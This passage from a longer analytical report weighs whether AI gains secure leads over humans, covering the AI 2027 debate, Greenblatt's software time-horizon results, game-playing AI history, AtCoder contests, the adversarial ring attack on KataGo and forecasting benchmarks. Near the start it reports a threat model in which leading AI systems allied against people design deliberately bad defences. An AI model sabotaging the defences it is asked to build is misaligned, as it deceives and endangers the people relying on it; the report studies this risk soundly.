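Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, but doubted that anyone trustworthy would be in a position to prepare. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American companies merge, and an AI system six months behind probably loses because the stronger one can think of an attack that the weaker one did not foresee. Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, added that AI systems would be designing the defences, and if the best of them were allied against people, they could supply bad defences.

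Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, was more hopeful. He thought a defender could tolerate a six-month lag because building things in the physical world takes years. He also thought a company could ask human experts to list the most promising defences and become suspicious if its AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would lead to action. He compared the company's staff to today's public, who can't agree on whether an AI developer's half-hearted reforms are a sign of bad intentions or just ordinary behaviour.

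Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had not read Buterin's article but challenged the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. One missing product doesn't prove much, but he is right that a defence has to exist before it can help, which lets attackers choose to act before it is built.

Most of these replies depend on a scenario in which one group of hostile AI systems is far ahead of everyone else. But in ordinary contests, rivals such as two supermarkets or two political parties can usually buy similar AI from the same few companies. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary rivalry than for the catastrophe he was writing about. Even there, it shows only that people with good AI can hold their own against others with good AI, not that they could do so without it.

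### An uneven transition

A middle position is that AI will win easily in some fields and remain mediocre in others for years. In one version, AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s could be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs, with the world economy growing by less than 10% a year. This forecast sets aside the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research. The contrast is plausible because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can reliably tell whether a manager handled a dispute well.

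Ryan Greenblatt, who asked MIRI for a citation in the exchange described earlier, gives evidence of such a gap within software engineering (SWE) in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas, he tentatively put the 50% time horizon of publicly available models at between a month and several years as of March 2026. That was about 20 times as long as on the standard set of tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. He had expected it to be only about four times as long. He thought the horizon was much shorter at a 90% success rate.

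Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI system can write its own tests, run its code against them, fix whatever fails and start again. A mistake then wastes a little time but rarely ruins the project. Easy checks also make the system easier for its developer to train. When a system can't check its work, it has to rely on judgment, which he finds poor in many fields and slower to improve.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He estimated that the AI completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, it made a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Greenblatt did not say what the tasks were, and the estimates of human time are his own, so outsiders can't check the comparison. But the difference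 is large enough that it would remain even if his estimates were off by a fair amount.

If the same pattern holds in contests, AI should pull ahead first where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in much of hacking. But opponents make checking harder, because a network defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. So easy, lasting checks are probably rarer in contests than in software, where a calculator program that passes its tests keeps passing them.

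Attack and defence also require different success rates. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a 50% chance of success, but a defender who stops only half of all attacks has failed. AI could therefore be much better than people at attack while it is still too unreliable to run a defence alone.

The gap might not last. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, partly because of these results. Some of that research is easy to check, such as writing a faster version of a program whose correct output is known. If AI speeds up that part enough, it could develop better judgment sooner. But he thought that, at the current rate of progress, AI was at least several years from matching the best human experts' sense of which experiments are worth running. How long the gap lasts depends on how much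 researchers can achieve without that sense.

### The points in dispute

Five disagreements account for most of the distance between these positions and the case for an early AI lead.

1. Does the record in games generalise? MIRI relies partly on Go, while Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because so much depends on fast calculation. Another board game would do little to settle this. Games with hidden information, several players or real conversation would be more informative.

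2. Is there room above the best humans? Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* proposes a test. If people are near the limit in forecasting, AI will level off at or slightly above the best of them, and if they are not, it will keep improving until it is far ahead. The article expects an answer in a year or two. Continued improvement would be strong evidence of room, but a plateau would be ambiguous, because AI developers might simply have run out of good methods for the time being.

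3. Does a lead survive opponents who adapt? Buterin expects defenders to use strong AI to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks that a lead of six months could be decisive. The answer probably differs between a contest that one surprise attack can end and one that goes on for decades.

4. Do wins in bounded contests carry over to open-ended ones? Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to shrink as plans get longer and involve more people. Their critics reply that good short-term decisions add up.

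5. Does winning lead to displacement? The defender of MIRI's essay expected employers to switch almost at once when a program became accurate enough for the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect law, habit and organisation to slow the change, and point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Both could be right about different employers. A trading firm can replace its software overnight, while an army may need years to change how it makes decisions.

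## Games and programming contests: how fast machines overtook people and how secure their lead is

Games give the best evidence on how long AI takes to overtake people, because programs have played people for decades and the results were usually recorded. In the table below, the poker entries are for two-player games, and "amateur level" ranges from beginner to decent club player because early records are poor.

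| Game | Amateur level | Professional level | Best-human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: Alex Bernstein's program plays at a rating of about 800. 1984: a small chess computer reaches 1631 | 1988: Deep Thought beats grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov 3½–2½. 2006: Rybka 1.2 has a higher rating than any human |
| Go | By 1987: programs beat beginners. About 2009: they play reasonably | October 2015: AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1. May 2017: it beats Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0 |
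| Poker | Late 1990s: Loki holds its own online against people playing for play money | 2008: Polaris wins three matches against professionals, loses two and draws one, with fixed bet sizes | January 2017: Libratus beats four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, with free bet sizes |
| StarCraft II | 2010: the computer opponents supplied with the game can beat beginners | December 2018: AlphaStar beats the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 | Not shown. October 2019: AlphaStar ranks above 99.8% of active players |

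AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to a rating above every human's, though its evidence for the 1957 starting rating is weak. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for the same progress in Go. The common story that chess was slow and Go was fast is therefore true only near the top, where chess programs took nine years to get from beating a grandmaster to beating the world champion, and Go programs took 19 months to get from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie.

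The crossing time, which starts at the level of a competent human, falls in between. Based on the dates given earlier, it was about eight years for Go and forty for chess, though only 22 for chess if we start from the small computer of 1984. For poker it was roughly twenty. StarCraft II has no crossing time yet, because AlphaStar never showed that it could reliably beat the best players.

A single match is weak evidence of when machines finished overtaking people. A player who wins 60% of games against an opponent will win three in a row 22% of the time, so AlphaGo's 3–0 win against Ke Jie did not prove much alone. Grace uses a later result to support the date. In October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the Elo formula implies that the new one would win more than half. This inference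 is reasonable, but it assumes that a single rating for each player can predict results between any two of them. Rock-paper-scissors violates that assumption, and Go programs later turned out to violate it badly too.

Chess ratings also show how fast programs were improving as they passed the best human. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the yearly lists of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which begin in 1984 with a top rating of 1631. According to AI Impacts, the top rating was 2902 by 2006 and 3558 by July 2020. It rose about 58 points a year up to the best human level and 47 points a year beyond it, so passing that level neither stopped progress nor sped it up. At 47 points a year, an engine level with the champion needs about four years to reach an expected score of 0.76 against them, and over eight years to reach 0.91.

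### Hand-built search and learned judgement

A traditional chess program has two parts. One part searches by listing the program's legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. The other scores the position at the end of each line with a formula that programmers wrote by hand, which might give nine points for a queen, five for a rook and a bonus for a safe king. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

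The number of positions grows exponentially as a program looks further ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means about 1.5 million lines of play, and each further move multiplies that by 35. Shortcuts help a lot, but programs still improved mainly in small steps, as engineers built faster machines, found better shortcuts and adjusted the formula. Deep Blue needed 480 specially designed chips to beat Kasparov by a single point. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates, from matches between old and new versions of Stockfish, that computing power explains 30–50% of a recent stretch of progress in chess and better software explains the rest. The matches used fast games, and the split might differ in slow ones.

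Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion lines. Worse, nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead in chess, but a large group of Go stones may be worth many points or none, depending on whether the opponent can capture it thirty moves later. In about 2006, programmers began scoring positions by playing many partly random games from each one to the end and counting the wins, which brought programs up to strong amateur level. AlphaGo then relied less on random play, using neural networks trained to recognize good positions and moves.

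KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, learns by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes its training. One output of its network suggests likely moves and another estimates the chance of winning. A search uses both to pick a better move than the network would pick alone. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict who won, which makes the next search stronger. After training equivalent to 513 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, KataGo could beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

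*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that calculation alone only narrowly beat the chess champion, and that computers far surpassed people when Stockfish added neural networks. I think this gives the networks too much credit. Rybka, which used a hand-written formula, was rated higher than any human in 2006, long before Stockfish added them. Hand-built methods took decades of work to succeed in chess, and in Go they never came close to the professionals.

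A crossing time therefore includes both the years people spend looking for a method and the time a program needs once they have one. AlphaZero covered the whole human range in chess in less than a day, using a method that took half a century to arrive. If a method that works in one domain carries over to the next, the program's training time is the better guide to how long the next crossing will take. The method may need changes, though. For StarCraft II, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on records of human games and then trained a league of programs against each other, because a program that practises only against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat those it has stopped using.

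### General models at AtCoder

Each of these programs plays one game or a small family of games. The clearest recent win by a more general model came in programming. AtCoder, a Japanese company, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals each year. Contestants in the algorithm division must find exact solutions to hard mathematical problems, while those in the heuristic division try to score as high as possible on one open-ended task with no perfect answer.

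The heuristic task in 2025 was to send robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (Hong, 2026) reports that contestants could add walls before the robots moved and could move robots in groups. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had helped OpenAI build a program for the video game Dota 2, decided that designing groups, routes and walls together would take too long. He put all the robots in one group, sent them along a set route, and improved the result by changing the walls. He then moved any stragglers one by one.

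Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's system, scoring about 1.81 trillion points to its 1.65 trillion, a margin of about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The system still beat the other 11 finalists. It ran for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as everyone else, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Two months earlier, Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* had called it a turning point when the company's own agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in an ordinary AtCoder contest. Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from one event.

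The contest was close in 2025, but OpenAI's system won easily in 2026, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic task that they expected to suit people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

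The algorithm division came next. OpenAI's models had not been good enough for it the year before. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that two hours in, the system had repeatedly tried and failed to solve the two hardest of the five problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. It still finished with all five solved and 8,300 points, while the best human had 4,300. There were two problems that no human solved.

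OpenAI did not name its 2025 model, which heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls specially adapted. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the 2026 system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release, plus a small harness, software that lets the model spend more computation on each problem. It had no internet access. The system was therefore much more general than AlphaGo. But this account comes from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, and developers train models heavily on code and other easily marked subjects. The contest also set no common limit on computation, so one person with a laptop competed against as much hardware as OpenAI chose to use. The result shows that AI can win, but not how much computation it needs to do so.

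In programming contests, AI systems went from the middle of the field at a school olympiad in 2024 to beating the best adults in the world by the summer of 2026, about two years later. The starting point was already high, since an average olympiad contestant is far better at these puzzles than most working programmers. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the school contest, OpenAI's system was at the 49th percentile in 2024 and would have placed sixth against 330 contestants in 2025. Publicly available models were a little behind. *LiveOIBench*, which compares 34 models with real contestants, found that GPT-5 beat most of them but not the top medallists.

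According to Understanding AI, 2026 was probably the last time people had a realistic chance in such a contest. I agree, largely because the contest ranks entrants by score. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), each contestant works alone on the same problem and may not publish a solution before the end. Nobody can study the system's habits for six months and then choose a problem it gets wrong. The organisers who picked a task to suit people came closest, but they could only guess what the system found hard. A cleverer opponent is unlikely to overturn such a large lead, because opponents can do nothing to lower the system's score.

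### General models in ordinary games

Language models without special training have been much weaker at board games than at programming. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs data-science contests, held a chess tournament for them. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, and Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the games, estimated their ratings at around 1200 and 800. Models have improved a great deal since, so these ratings are out of date, but general ability was uneven at the time, as the same generation of models was winning medals in mathematics. Poker tournaments between language models are weak evidence of how they would do against professionals.

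A model that is allowed to write and run code can download the chess engine Stockfish and beat any human player. Whether this counts as the model outperforming people depends on the purpose of the comparison. For an employer or a general, it is as good as the model playing well itself, but the model's own play is better evidence for forecasts about domains where no comparable program exists.

In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that in 2026 Grok 5 would play the best human team at League of Legends, a fast video game for teams of five. He proposed that the model see only what a person sees on the monitor and react and click no faster than a person. The match does not appear to have taken place. It would be a harder test than OpenAI's Dota 2 program faced when it beat the world champions in 2019, because that program read the state of the game directly and played a version with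 a restricted choice of characters.

### How an attacker beat KataGo

The results so far measure how well a system does against opponents trying to play well. Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an opponent tries only to beat one particular system. They targeted KataGo, which they expected to be hard to exploit because it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

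The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network and see its output, but they did not look inside the network. They trained an attacking program from scratch by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program would use its own network to predict its opponent's.

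An untrained program loses every game to a champion, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo first and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Once the attacker could beat the final version playing without search, they let KataGo search further ahead before each move.

The first attacker won on something close to a technicality. It scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if the game were over. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and the stones cost KataGo that territory under the computer rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of its games this way when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

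So they repeated the training against the repaired program, and this time the attacker found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million positions a move, which takes a good home computer over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

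Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, or six years of work on a single V100 chip. A company could afford that, but a hobbyist could not easily. The attacker is not a good Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Since professionals beat amateurs, the results form a cycle, which Elo ratings cannot describe.

People could then copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat anyone. The trick was easy to learn because it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. A person who knows that KataGo misjudges rings can set one up in many ways and adjust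 when the bot does something unexpected. The attacking program was worse at adapting. Against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, while people using the same idea beat both. A Go player in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* thinks the attacker had memorised particular sequences that happen to work on KataGo.

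Thousands of enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness. They used it to improve their Go, so they had no reason to try moves that would be terrible against anyone else.

### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring of stones was already forming. The old attacker stopped working. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions a move.

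Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was a set of later versions of KataGo that had trained much longer on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker learned to beat the latest KataGo. The third was a Go program trained from scratch using a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness.

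| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table use some version of the ring. Another attacker uses a new trick that gets the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rules forbid KataGo from recapturing. The trick won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

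With the defences in place, attackers needed more computing power and won less often. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when that program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Any fixed attack is easy to defend against once the defender has seen it. But even the best-defended program lost two games in five to a strategy that a novice can learn to stop. The defended programs could not learn the general idea. A person can easily see that a longer ring, or a ring with a different shape inside it, is the same trap, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

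The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from one kind of network, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Playing against a copy of itself gives a program an equally strong opponent, which is good practice, but the copy has the same blind spots. If KataGo misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither copy will attack it, so the mistake never loses a game. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in an unexploitable strategy, but nobody can run a program for long enough to reach one in Go.

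*When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds brittleness in other programs trained by self-play, mostly on small versions of poker. Its attacker removes some of a player's options when they matter most. In the smallest version of one family of poker games, this did 2.2 times as much damage as removing options at random, and in the largest version it did 4.8 times as much. The players did not recover with more training. These results are weaker evidence about ordinary play than the KataGo attack, because a poker opponent cannot remove a player's options, though opponents in war and business sometimes can.

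Poker also offers the best example of a secure lead. Its strongest programs track how much better each alternative choice would have done, and shift towards the choices that would have done better. In two-player games the average strategy moves towards an equilibrium. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of this method to make Cepheus, which plays two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They calculated directly that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand on average. Libratus, which played the much larger game with free bet sizes, had no such guarantee. But during its match the professionals compared notes each evening about its weaknesses, and each night the program worked out better responses to the bets they had been using against it. Updating a system during a contest in this way makes it harder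 to exploit than one that stays fixed, such as a frozen copy of KataGo.

### A human win with a handicap

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone head start. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, estimates that this was worth about 18 points. Shin chose two stones because he thought people cannot beat AI in an even game and three stones would have made him the favourite. He lost the first game after KataGo played an odd early move. He thought the move was a slight mistake, but it made a month of preparation useless. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

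Before the match, some analysts suggested that Shin might need six handicap stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the professional Park Jung-sang as saying that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from AI. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. His caution was justified, because a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three 22% of the time.

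Shin seems to have won by ordinary good play. In the last game he avoided fights, held on to his territory, and noticed that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind, as one might expect of a program that learned by playing an equally strong opponent, against whom wild gambles rarely work. Together with the ring attack, the match shows that a program can be very strong on average and still be easy to exploit. A good amateur using the attack could give an unpatched KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win, even though the best player in the world needs two extra stones against it in ordinary play.

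A system's average results are a good guide to how it will do against opponents who cannot practise against it or have no reason to. If opponents can run their own copy for months, as anyone can with KataGo, a better guide is how hard someone has tried to break it. Keeping the system private and updating it often makes an attack slower and more expensive. But privacy is only partial protection, since the ring trick worked on Go programs whose workings were secret.

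### Why chess engines may be different

Chess engines have no known weakness of this kind, though they once had a similar one. Strong players used to lock the pawns together and wait while the engine, which could not find a plan, made aimless or overambitious moves. Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka that way in a fast online game in 2008. Engines have since become so strong that nobody wins like this any more.

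Game engines still misjudge some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that Stockfish does not evaluate every position better than every person, but that this hardly matters because it wins anyway. To exploit a position that Stockfish misjudges, an opponent must first reach it while Stockfish plays better on nearly every move. The ring attack works because KataGo does not detect the danger at any step, and the eventual damage is large enough to lose a game it was winning.

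Chess may be safer because a chess engine can often detect a threat by searching a few moves further, whereas the capture of a ring in Go may be many moves away. Chess engines also regularly play other engines with different habits, whose developers would be glad to find a flaw. These explanations are guesses. The absence of a known attack is only limited evidence of safety, because KataGo also had no known weakness of this kind for its first three years. An obvious test would be to train an attacker against Stockfish with as much computing power as the Go attack used. If the attacker failed, chess would be good evidence that a very large lead can also be secure.

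## Forecasting and trading: is there room above the best humans?

The Brier score is one way to rank the entrants in a forecasting tournament. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs many of the contests between people and AI, compares two sides with a logarithm:

AI's head-to-head score = 100 × ln(AI's probability for what happened / humans' probability for what happened)

Suppose an AI system gives an event a 60% chance and a team of people gives it 70%. If the event happens, the AI scores −15. If it doesn't, the AI scores 29, because it gave "no" a 40% chance and the team gave it only 30%. A score of zero means the two did equally well. Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The logarithm penalizes false certainty more, since a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong loses an unlimited number of points.

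Forecasting becomes adversarial once people trade on their forecasts. On Kalshi, an American prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a forecast of 50%. A trader who knows that the true chance is 60% can buy at 50 cents and make an average of 10 cents a contract at the sellers' expense. But if many traders know it, they bid the price up to 60 cents and nobody makes money, although their forecasts are as accurate as before. To profit, a trader has to be more accurate than the price, so AI could become much better than people at forecasting without making much money from it.

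### People and AI on the same questions

The fairest comparison so far is FutureEval, a Metaculus series in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on the site, answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, or bots, answered in the last ninety minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus made a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the 99 could not get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

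| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A year later the difference was 0.3%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. But that figure implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be several per cent better. The result is parity, and it doesn't settle whether AI will pass the professionals by mid-2027,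 as Metaculus (2026) projected in February.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a team of all 274 would have scored −12.1.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the season that ended on 5 September 2026, the first season won by an AI. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

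The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they forecast only about four months ahead. Points go to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favours entrants who update often, and a bot can update as often as its owner likes. With only about fifty questions, luck matters too. Preseen, a start-up whose AI came third in the spring Cup, had a system in about 40th place partway through the summer. Metaculus says the next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

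Even so, some skilled forecasters have changed their minds. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with Preseen, so he has seen such systems first-hand but is not neutral.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

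The best-known claim of parity comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. In July 2026 the top system belonged to Cassi, a British start-up. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a probability.

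If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. These results don't establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest one. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters made a single set of predictions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data, notes this. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that they worked mostly alone and barely updated their answers. They normally argue with each other and revise, and the company cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also doubts that the market questions test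 judgement. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer either fairly well using a database.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters and the newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. He has invited the leading AI companies to a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring, but none had accepted when he wrote.

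Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main points are sound. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the age of the baseline among its own caveats and said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The benchmark also has a bias against AI. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares one AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This matters less for a system like Cassi's, which is itself a small crowd of models.

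Most of the other objections don't apply to FutureEval, because both sides get the same questions and the human forecasters can talk to each other. In July Good Judgment itself cited the large margin by which Metaculus's professionals had been winning, but the two results published since then show almost no margin. Hatch's remaining objection is that these professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who go through a separate selection and work in a particular way. Only a direct contest would show whether that difference matters. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result seems to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaw unless the design changes.

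Comparisons over time also need care, because the benchmark's published index changes even when the forecasts get no better or worse. Epoch AI explains that the index, after an adjustment for difficulty, gives 100% for perfect forecasts and 50% for uninformed guesses. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. The AI did catch up, but Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index fell only because the pool of questions became harder.

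All these tests measure how well forecasters predict what will happen, but anyone facing an opponent needs to know how the outcome depends on their own actions. A supermarket, for example, wants to know whether cutting its prices would lead a rival to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Its experts thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Cassi is more confident about its conditional forecasts and says it already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*.

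Conditional forecasts are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing them in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results over many runs. Long-range forecasts have no such shortcut, so a ten-year forecast made by a system in 2026 can't be scored until 2036.

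### Does anyone beat the market price?

Entrants on ForecastBench see a market price for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due, and can do fairly well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

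Dominus measured how much information entrants add to the market price. For each market question, the benchmark subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a score of zero matches the market and a negative score beats it. These squared errors run from 0 to 1 and are half the values on the Brier scale used earlier. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 on a different set of questions. Of the 527 entries that Dominus could test, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

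The correction is necessary because some entries will look good by luck. If 527 people each toss a coin ten times, about six of them will get nine or more heads. By Dominus's count, 90 entries might have been no better or worse than the market, and about two of those should appear to beat it by chance. Exactly two entries appeared to beat it, Cassi and the superforecasters.

Dominus still thinks it fair to judge these two without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Chance would then produce a result as good as the superforecasters' only 1.7% of the time, and one as good as Cassi's 0.4% of the time. The argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for topping the same leaderboard.

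The test is also stricter than Dominus's summary of it. Dominus says nobody demonstrably beats the price they were shown, but the score uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, when the market had ten more days of news. The institute told Dominus that this later price is the right standard for systems with tools, which can look it up. Dominus estimates that copying the older price would earn 70.9 on the index. About a quarter of the 273 systems on the leaderboard scored higher, though luck may explain some of those scores.

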